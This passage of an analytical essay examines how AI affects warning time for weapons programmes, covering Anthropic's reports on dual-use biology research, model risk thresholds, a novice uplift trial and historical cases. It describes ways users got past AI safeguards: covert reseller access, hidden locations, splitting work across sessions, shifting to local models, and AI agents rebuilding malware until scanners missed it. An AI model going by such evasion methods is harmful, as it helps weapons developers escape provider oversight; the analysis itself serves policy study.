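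The providers' most serious limitation is that they have no records of models people run on their own computers. The Chinese researcher whose software listed targets in Taiwan had already connected it to a model on an internal network. The Chinese law-enforcement user described teams that relied mainly on locally installed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Both came to a provider's attention only because they also used Claude or ChatGPT for some of the work.

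Published cases may make this problem worse. They help other AI companies recognise similar projects, but weapons developers also learn from them that somebody may be reading their requests. A developer who can manage with a slightly weaker model then has a good reason to install one locally.

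## Biology research whose purpose cannot be read

The Anthropic report that describes missile and drone software also covers five cases of biology research. The missile developers hid their goals and split their work across many sessions, but Anthropic could still piece together what they were building. In the biology cases, Anthropic could not tell from a detailed research plan whether the work was meant for medicine or weapons.

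Intent-based warning needs evidence of purpose, so it works badly for research like this. Capability-based warning depends only on what people could do, so it also covers a great many people who will never do it.

### Five projects with two possible uses

All five projects had a plausible medical reason. The table sets it beside the possible military interest and the facts that worried Anthropic.

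| Research | Medical reason | Possible military interest | What raised concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Better vaccines and treatments | A virus that spreads more easily or evades immunity | The work was to take place at a military institute |
| Bird flu in mammals | Recognising dangerous natural strains early | A strain that could cause a pandemic | The user hid their location and identity |
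| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Learning how to weaken a virus | Knowing which genes defeat the immune system | A state-linked laboratory; covert access to Claude |
| Animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | State support; earlier concerns about toxin research in that country |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly new drugs | New poisons | Deliberately vague progress reports |

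In May 2026 Claude's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for the chikungunya research. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. That is a reason for concern, though armies also study mosquito-borne diseases because soldiers catch them.

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The scientists later used Claude to edit documents about the research. From these, Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal. The documents emphasised that the changes removed functions from the virus. This wording may have been a disguise or it may have been accurate, since vaccines are commonly based on weakened viruses.

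The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. This type of flu has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, which mostly gave clerical help. The research group probably had samples of the virus. Even a project with peaceful aims could create a dangerous strain and accidentally release it, and evidence about intent would not warn of that.

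In the orthopoxvirus case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. The project aimed to find genes that the virus uses to shut down an immune defence, and to show that removing one makes the virus milder. Claude's filters allowed this because the stated goal was a weaker virus. But knowing which gene has this effect would also help somebody who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus.

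The venom researcher built a catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones. The researcher in the last case used Claude to help write quarterly reports for a national research programme and told it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. Such vagueness looks suspicious in a public programme, but it could also be ordinary caution, since scientists often withhold details that a competitor could publish or patent first.

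ABC News' headline *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) fits the original chikungunya request better than the other cases. The filters let the orthopoxvirus application through and did little to hinder either toxin project before Anthropic banned the accounts.

### Why Anthropic did not claim intent

Anthropic wrote that the users were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. This was fair to people who may have done nothing wrong, but as a result outsiders cannot check the cases and the scientists cannot answer the suspicion.

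According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic suspected that all five researchers either had ties to a government or military in a country where it does not offer Claude, or had hidden who and where they were. A scientist in such a country has to conceal their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research, so concealment is weaker evidence of weapons work than the military institute and the vague reports, which fewer innocent projects would have.

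The concealment made enforcement easier. Anthropic banned the users in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, so it never had to decide what the research was for. A government would have to decide that before accusing another country of making biological weapons.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that users seldom state a weapons purpose (Leong 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The company considers open malice a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. A filter that looks for stated intent will therefore catch mostly amateurs, while a state programme can present each request as vaccine research.

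The user may even believe the work is vaccine research. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, where it says most researchers thought their work was basic or defensive. However, the former scientists Zilinskas interviewed had known they were working on weapons. If a programme does keep its staff ignorant of its purpose, an analyst could read everything a scientist wrote, and judge the scientist's intentions correctly, without learning what the programme was for.

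Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though the company did not say how many.

Anthropic had already narrowed this search to institutions it had reason to distrust, and most of what it found was still innocent. If only one of the 35 efforts served a weapons programme, an investigator who suspected them all would be wrong about the other 34. Specialists could study 35 projects closely, but not the 100,000 computing jobs in the earlier data-centre example. However, these 35 are only the efforts that one company could connect to those institutions in a month.

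### Two older tests

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 makes purpose the legal test. In its first article, which does not list forbidden microbes, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

This wording covers agents that nobody had invented in 1972 and lets doctors keep dangerous microbes to make vaccines. But somebody has to judge whether a peaceful justification is genuine, and the convention has no inspectors to do so.

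The quantity of a material sometimes shows what it is for. Iraq, for example, could not pass off 39 tonnes of growth media as hospital supplies. But a grant application or a computer model of a toxin involves no quantity to assess. Each of the five projects could be justified as peaceful, and the convention's list of forbidden activities does not mention research.

Iran's breakout time is the best-known measure of capability. It is the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. In simplified form:

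$$t = \frac{W}{C}$$

*W* is the enrichment work still to be done, and *C* is how much of it the country's centrifuges can do in a given time. As an invented example, suppose a bomb's worth of uranium takes 5,000 units of work and the centrifuges do 5,000 units a year, so breakout time is one year. If the country has already done nine-tenths of the work and doubled its capacity, breakout time falls to a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days.

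The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep breakout time at about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later added better centrifuges and enriched more uranium. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days.

Analysts can calculate breakout time without knowing what Iran's leaders intend, if inspectors can measure the uranium and count the centrifuges. But the figure leaves out the time needed to build a warhead, and it can fall close to zero in a country that has not decided to build one. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that American agencies still judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Three months later Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Israel also said that Iran had begun work on a weapon, so the case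 for the strikes did not rest on breakout time alone. Whether Iran would have built a bomb is still disputed.

Biology has no equivalent of the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Microbes multiply, the equipment is common, and people's skill matters a great deal. Newer measures of capability therefore try to estimate how much AI adds to what people can already do.

### What developers' thresholds measure

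Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the definition used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Now a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but it also appears to leave more room for a model to help a moderately resourced team a great deal without reaching the threshold.

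In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The system card reproduced in *Claude Fable 5* calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In July Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

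"Treats as having" is a weaker claim than "has shown to have", because a company can apply the CB-1 safeguards as a precaution, without evidence that any novice has made a weapon with the model's help.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the next model in the series, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. It found that the decision rested mostly on tests run by people, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Such tests resemble real use more closely than a multiple-choice exam, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat, and their results depend on the testers' skill.

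A threshold also reduces a gradual change to a yes or no. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against CB-2 risks while maintaining that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. It proposes intermediate warning levels, with triggers chosen before the tests so that a company cannot explain away an unwelcome result. The proposal is sensible because outsiders currently learn only whether a model is above or below the threshold.

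Anthropic responds to its own uncertainty by restricting capability and then making exceptions. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, refuses certain high-risk biology tasks. After the five cases, Anthropic concluded that a filter could not reliably detect intent, and that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological help. Anthropic then does not have to guess the purpose of every request, but honest scientists who have not been vetted cannot get that help.

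### Expert opinion and a laboratory trial

Governments can also ask specialists what AI makes possible. For a September 2025 report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka had experts assess each stage of weapons development, from research to delivery, then discussed the results with experts at a workshop. They judged where AI might matter by whether a task had already become digital. Scientists can store a microbe's genome as data, for example, so AI can work on it directly. AI can affect non-digital tasks only through machines such as DNA synthesisers.

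They concluded that AI was bringing gradual change, not yet a revolution, and summed up its effect on biological weapons as "new efficiencies, old hurdles". Producing, delivering and keeping control of the weapon remained difficult. They also stressed that greater capability leads to a weapon only if somebody wants one, and that policy can influence whether anybody does.

Bajema and Zarka favoured experts who advise governments, because they found much of the literature speculative and historical cases scarce. Those experts know the practical obstacles well, but a government that consults them is partly hearing its own advisers' views again.

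A randomised trial gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Their tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a procedure to follow, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

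Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks that counted as success, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Both the trial's planners and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected a quite different result.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
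| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Their errors are a good reason to be cautious about expert surveys, including reassuring ones.

The result does not show that AI was useless. With only nine successes in all, one more in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

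Hong and colleagues therefore looked at smaller steps. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. When they combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

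The participants' behaviour suggests why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not recognise the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. Four in ten members of the AI group never gave a model an image.

The trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which a small group would first have to obtain.

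The trial provides almost no evidence about the people in Anthropic's five cases. They were trained scientists, some at well-equipped institutes, who could recognise a wrong answer and already knew how to work in a laboratory. Any help they got from AI was probably with planning, analysis and writing, which the trial did not measure.

### Warning about a class of weapons

None of these measures predicts a particular weapon. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who all work or hold guest posts at Los Alamos, argue that a government can manage without such a prediction. They say it is often easier to give useful warning about a class of threats than to understand in detail how someone would create one.

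They support this by looking at how AI changes research in general. One weather model, for instance, ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have taken more than two decades to deliver that:

$$1.5 \times \log_2 45{,}000 \approx 23\ \text{years}$$

An analyst extrapolating from the progress of the time in 2015 would have missed the advance by a wide margin. But the analyst could have warned, without knowing how the model worked, that weapons simulations, which solve similar problems, might suddenly get faster too.

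Generous and colleagues think the most exposed problems are those where a computer can check an answer cheaply. They estimate that a human team might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Only one needs to succeed. Their other examples include explosive charges and submarine detection.

The argument is convincing for code-breaking but weaker for biology. A computer can verify at once that it has broken a code, but somebody has to test in a laboratory whether an altered virus behaves as intended, which is slow and may leave evidence. A warning that AI could speed up all biological research is also too broad to give a government much idea of where to look.

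Their main proposal is a large AI facility at the national laboratories, where scientists would find out what adversaries could discover. Their own employer would likely benefit. The plan also has a risk that they acknowledge for new weapons but not for this research. A rival that learned a laboratory was using AI to search for threats could reasonably suspect it of searching for weapons.

They concede that governments are very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. That reluctance is sometimes a mistake, and whether it is depends on what the response costs. As a rough rule, a response is worth its cost if

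$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *C* is the cost of responding and *L* is the loss the response would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine reserve costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of losses in an attack. It is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 0.5 per cent. If a military strike on a suspect laboratory would prevent the same loss but cost $100 billion in deaths, retaliation and lost trust, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

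A warning about a class of weapons can justify the vaccine reserve, better disease monitoring and the screening of DNA orders, because none of these requires the government to know who might attack. Some of the money is well spent even if the warning is false, since monitoring also detects natural outbreaks of bird flu. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the five cases, Gounder (2026) points to gaps in American rules on DNA screening and risky research, which could be closed without establishing what the five scientists intended.

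Iraq showed that a general warning is not enough to act against a particular country. In 1995 inspectors inferred from missing growth media that Iraq had made biological weapons, and they were right. In a September 2002 dossier, the British government again cited growth media that Iraq had not accounted for, as part of its case that Iraq still had such weapons. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no biological weapons stockpile, even though Iraq had once had the capability and its records still did not add up.

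A government can investigate a suspicion at less expense than buying vaccines or going to war. If it knew which military institute had planned the chikungunya research, it could ask to visit. The Biological Weapons Convention commits its members to consult one another about such suspicions, but it does not oblige the institute's government to allow a visit.

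## How much warning time the cases leave

A government can investigate a suspicious laboratory or build a new defence only if it gets warning early enough. A flight test gave other countries about six years' warning of China's DF-17 missile, but Iraq's purchases of growth media gave them no usable warning of its biological weapons.

The table starts from the earliest dated trace that an outsider could have noticed, even if nobody did.

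| Case | First trace | Recognised | Used or fielded | Indicator that carried the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's DF-17 missile | January 2014 | Within days | 2020 | Flight test |
| Iraq's biological weapons | 1988 | Winter 1994–95 | Bombs filled about 1990 | Procurement |
| Soviet Biopreparat programme | Unknown; accident at an army site in April 1979 | 1989 | Unknown | A defector |
| Computers for China's nuclear weapons laboratory | November 2020 or earlier | 2023 | Unknown | Procurement |
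| Disputed Chinese nuclear test | June 2020 | American accusation in February 2026; still disputed | Unknown | Seismic signal |
| Aires Tide, a test vehicle designed with AI | January 2025 | June 2026 | Not a weapon; dropped in May 2026 | The agency's own announcement |
| Stuxnet | November 2005 | June 2010 | Autumn 2007 | Code |
| fast16 | 2017 | Found 2019, explained 2026 | Unknown | Code |
| PIPEDREAM | Unknown | Early 2022 | No known use by February 2023 | Unknown |
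| Guided rocket in Yemen | Unknown | Unknown; by August 2026 | Test-fired, date unknown | Provider records |
| Russian drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | By the end of August 2026 | No known use | Provider records |
| Chikungunya research | May 2026 | Purpose still unknown | No known weapon | Provider records |

The table omits US maintenance of warheads without explosive tests, because the United States never hid it, and the experiments on chips' power draw, because they involved no weapons programme.

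Recognition often took years: about four and a half for Stuxnet, at least six for Iraq's growth media, and nine for fast16, counting from the leak of its name to the explanation of what it did. These public dates may make intelligence agencies look slower than they are, because a government that recognises a weapon early often keeps quiet about it. But the table also leaves out every weapon that nobody has recognised yet, which makes the agencies look faster.

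Anthropic recognised the Russian drone project within about three and a half months of its start, before any known flight. In Yemen, the company was too late to stop the guided rocket's test, but it may have found the same group's ballistic missile project very early. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot*, the group wanted the missile to have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and Anthropic reported no test of it. A missile with that range needs large engines and flight tests, so governments that received Anthropic's information may have years before anyone can use the missile.

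### A slow programme and a fast one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs 120 months to field a new weapon: 60 for design, 36 for testing and 24 for production. The first trace, perhaps an order for unusual equipment, appears in month 24, which gives outsiders 96 months of lead time. If analysts need 24 months to recognise what the trace means, the usable warning time is 72 months.

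If AI makes design ten times faster and testing twice as fast, while production takes as long as before, the programme shrinks to 48 months: 6 for design, 18 for testing and 24 for production. Outsiders notice nothing until testing begins, so the lead time is 42 months. Recognition still takes 24 of those months, leaving 18.

Both results come from the same formula:

$$U = (1-f)D + T + P - R$$

*U* is the usable warning time. *D*, *T* and *P* are the months that design, testing and production take, and *R* is the time analysts need for recognition. *f* is the share of design complete when the first trace appears. It is 0.4 in the slow programme, where the trace appears 24 months into a 60-month design stage, and 1 in the fast one.

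The fast programme is 60 per cent shorter than the slow one, but it leaves 75 per cent less usable warning time. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the fast programme | Lead time, in months | Usable warning time, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 18 |
| Design takes the original 60 months | 42 | 18 |
| First trace appears 40 per cent of the way through design | 45.6 | 21.6 |
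| Testing takes the original 36 months | 60 | 36 |
| Production is twice as fast | 30 | 6 |
| First trace appears only when production starts | 24 | 0 |
| Recognition takes 12 months | 42 | 30 |
| Recognition takes 36 months | 42 | 6 |

Design is the work AI speeds up most, but its length doesn't affect the warning time if outsiders notice nothing before testing starts. It therefore doesn't matter much that a tenfold speed-up is more than the sevenfold one the National Nuclear Security Administration claimed for Aires Tide.

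Fast design also makes early indicators less valuable. In the slow programme, a trace 40 per cent of the way through design gives 36 months more warning than one at the start of testing, but in the fast programme it gives less than four months more. An intelligence agency could become very good at noticing computer orders or scientists who stop publishing and still gain little time against a fast programme.

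Recognition time is the most important assumption, because it has varied from days to years in real cases and the watching side can do more to shorten it than any other part. Each extra month of recognition time removes a month of usable warning in both programmes, but the fast one has far fewer months to begin with. About 55 months passed between Stuxnet's first trace and its discovery. With a delay that long, analysts would still have 41 months of warning in the slow programme, but in the fast one they would recognise the weapon 13 months after its users had it.

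The formula may even overstate the warning time for fast programmes. It treats recognition time as independent of everything else, but a programme that needs fewer tests gives analysts less evidence, so they may take longer to recognise it.

### Twelve years in America, a few weeks in Ukraine

Major American weapons programmes take even longer, on average, than the invented slow programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 of the Pentagon's largest. The 43 that had given troops a first usable version took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, to do so. Another 17 unfinished programmes were expected to take an average of 149 months, or just over 12 years.

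Even the 12-year figure is probably too low. It leaves out six programmes whose delivery dates are still being revised, mostly because of long delays. It also leaves out programmes that the Pentagon cancels, since they never deliver anything. In late 2025, for example, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

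The Pentagon has a faster route with a target of five years, but it has been unreliable despite money and urgency. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technologies that were not ready. GAO found that some programmes completed it without producing anything troops could use. The invented fast programme, at four years, would have to finish a year sooner than this route's target.

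If a rival's programmes run late as American ones do, other countries get more warning than its official schedule suggests. Counting on that would be risky, because the American averages mostly describe large, expensive systems such as ships, aircraft and satellites, bought through a slow bureaucracy. A small missile or software could take much less time, and so could a similar project in another country.

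Drones in Ukraine change far faster. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the journalist David Axe cites a summer 2025 estimate by Samuel Bendett, a specialist in drone warfare, that both sides were developing new drones and new defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months. Axe puts the American cycle at three or four years and says that Ukrainian tactics and technology evolve 12 times faster. Twelve is the lowest ratio between these figures, since three years is 12 times as long as three months but 78 times as long as two weeks.

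Other specialists describe a similar pace. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister who wants Western armies to learn from his country, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that Ukrainian innovation often takes months or weeks, and occasionally days. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, also describes cycles of weeks. It draws on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers, officials and other specialists, all Ukrainian or Australian, so its evidence about Russian developers is indirect.

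Zagorodnyuk thinks drones are causing a revolution in warfare, while Molloy, quoted in UNSW's *World first report reveals the realities of drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026), sees "evolution, not revolution" in how armies manoeuvre. For warning time, the pace of change matters more than whether it is called a revolution.

Fighting in late 2025 shows how quickly an advantage can disappear. From October, Russian forces used thick fog to hide their armoured vehicles from Ukrainian drones, most of which had daylight cameras. In early November the vehicles broke through around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukrainian units then began fitting many more drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and had fallen to about four by the end of the month.

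Axe attributes the fall to the thermal cameras. They probably helped, but Russia also lost 35,000 killed and wounded in December, so the cameras may not explain all of it. The episode took about three months, roughly the upper end of Bendett's range.

Drones and the jammers that block their radio signals have gone through similar exchanges. In 2023 small attack drones mostly used two radio bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, so they have no radio link to jam.

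Ukrainian firms were producing up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026, according to Just Security. These small aircraft chase incoming drones, so Ukraine doesn't have to use an expensive missile on each one. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia has responded by fitting some of its long-range drones with jammers to disrupt the interceptors.

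A company can sometimes respond faster than an army. Russia had been using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to control drones far behind Ukrainian lines. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit supply lines at long range, but that Russian forces were looking for alternatives.

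Developers of a new camera or radio start with a working drone and a factory that already makes it, so their work is not comparable to developing a new submarine. Zagorodnyuk attributes the speed to close contact between soldiers and manufacturers. AI is not the main reason. He writes that people still do most of the thinking behind drone warfare, and that fully autonomous weapons often disappoint. Once a state has the basic weapon, it could therefore update it very quickly without any help from AI.

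The enemy often learns of an improvement to a drone when the drone arrives, so it has almost no warning time. Both armies cope by responding quickly. This works because one improved drone rarely does decisive damage before the other side can counter it. A government could not safely rely on the same approach against a nuclear warhead or a contagious virus.

### Which responses fit into the time left

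Suppose a government has just recognised a threat. The time it needs depends on what it wants to do.

| Response | Approximate time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an AI user's accounts | 10 days | Investigating and stopping one hacking operation |
| Patch software | 90 days | A common deadline for a software maker to fix a flaw |
| Produce a vaccine | 100 days (goal); 326 days (Covid-19) | From identifying the pathogen to a vaccine ready for first authorisation |
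| Build a new defence system quickly | 5 years | The Pentagon's target for its faster route |
| Build a new defence system normally | Just over 12 years | The average that unfinished American programmes expect |
| Agree a treaty | 20 months, plus negotiations | From signing to entry into force, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The ten-day figure comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the size of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The group had already targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them.

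The 90 days for a patch comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws and has traditionally given software makers that long before publishing what it found. Makers can fix an urgent flaw much faster, but customers must then install the patch, and an industrial plant may have to wait to do so until it can stop its machines.

An attack can be over within hours. Anthropic reported a recent case in which criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A patch released the next day would protect other companies but not that one.

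The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of scientists recognising a pandemic threat. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December. Vaccinating most of the population took longer still.

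A patch, an account ban and a vaccine would all fit into the fast programme's 18 months, but that time is available only because the invented weapon needs testing and a factory. Patches defend against malicious software and vaccines against pathogens, and both kinds of weapon may leave no usable warning. Vaccine developers usually start work when people are already ill. A suspicious DNA order could let them start earlier if it revealed which pathogen to prepare for.

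New defence systems have the opposite problem. The weapons they protect against mostly give some warning, but the systems take too long to build. Even the slow programme's 72 months is less than half the time a typical unfinished American programme is expected to take. If the United States had started such a programme on the same day as its rival, it would have finished 29 months later. The Pentagon's five-year route would just fit into 72 months if it met its target, but not into 18.

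Generous and colleagues describe this as two clocks running at different speeds. One measures how long a country takes to develop its defences, and the other how quickly science gives its rivals new options. Defence planners have relied on the clocks staying roughly in step, but Generous and colleagues expect AI to change that. They note that even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade. The first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

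Their answer is to prepare a wide range of weapons in advance, so that a rival who found a way to defeat one would still have to fear the others. Warning would then matter less, because the response would already exist. They acknowledge that this could also start an arms race. Any rival watching the preparations would have to decide whether they were defensive.

Treaties usually take years as well. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty for several years before it opened for signature in July 1968, and it took another 20 months to enter into force. The 1996 test-ban treaty is still not in force. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was faster. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July to agree the ban, and it was in force by 10 October. They moved quickly partly because their governments had been discussing a test ban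 since the 1950s.

### Can faster analysis win the time back?

AI can speed up the search for weapons as well as their development. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected more capable systems to give decision-makers extra time to prevent or prepare for crises. They thought AI would be most useful for tracking signs of conflict in larger amounts of data and working out what might happen immediately after a shock. This could help most in places that intelligence agencies usually neglect. They cited as promising a company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an American military system that forecast Taliban attacks.

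But in April 2025 they found no system that could reliably predict such events. AI models have improved a great deal since, but the two main obstacles identified then don't depend only on the models. Major geopolitical events are rare, and the records of past ones are patchy and inconsistent. Individual decisions, such as the fruit seller's self-immolation that set off the Arab Spring, are also hard to predict. They therefore want governments to improve their data before trying to build one large simulation of the world.

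Recognising a weapon that already exists may be easier than predicting a war. AI has shortened the analysis of fast16 from weeks to hours. An AI system could also read procurement notices in many languages and compare them with satellite images far faster than a person.

Suppose that, of the 24 months for recognition in the fast programme, analysts spend 16 collecting and sorting evidence and 8 working out what it means. If AI makes the collecting and sorting ten times faster, recognition takes 9.6 months, and the usable warning time rises from 18 months to 32.4. Because analysts cannot recognise a trace before it appears, even instant recognition would provide only 42 months, compared with the 72 that the slow programme left.

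The eight months of interpretation may be harder to shorten. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that AI can detect and classify unusual activity in seconds, but that leaders still have to judge what it means. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether China was sending a political message, trying to intimidate Taiwan or preparing for war.

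Phua also cites two false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly indicated an incoming missile attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to decide whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither warning led to a counterattack, and in both cases people had some time to reconsider. Both crises lasted minutes, so they are limited evidence about programmes that take years. He also has no measurements of how much AI can speed up interpretation. But the biology cases support his argument, since Anthropic had detailed research plans and still could not tell what the work was for.

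Faster collection can create more work for analysts. If a system examines ten times as many purchases with the same rate of false alarms, it will raise about ten times as many false alarms. Analysts would then need better evidence about each purchase to avoid falling behind.

People under observation can also use AI to avoid detection. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, the agents rebuilt the software until the product no longer detected it. A method of recognising malicious software may therefore stop working within hours. A state cannot rebuild a uranium enrichment plant as easily once another government has found it.

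Deciding what to do also uses up warning time. If a government and its allies took a year to agree on a response, the 32.4 months of warning would fall to 20.4. Short warning puts pressure on governments to act before anyone is sure what the evidence means, and a precaution can look threatening to the other side. Phua suggests asking whether other countries can see the response, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments, and whether it rules out other options.

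By those standards, ordering more satellite images requires much less evidence than moving missiles closer to a rival. A new missile defence is harder to judge. If it takes five years to build and the usable warning time is 18 months, the government has to start building before it is sure the threat exists, and the rival may see the construction as preparation for an attack.
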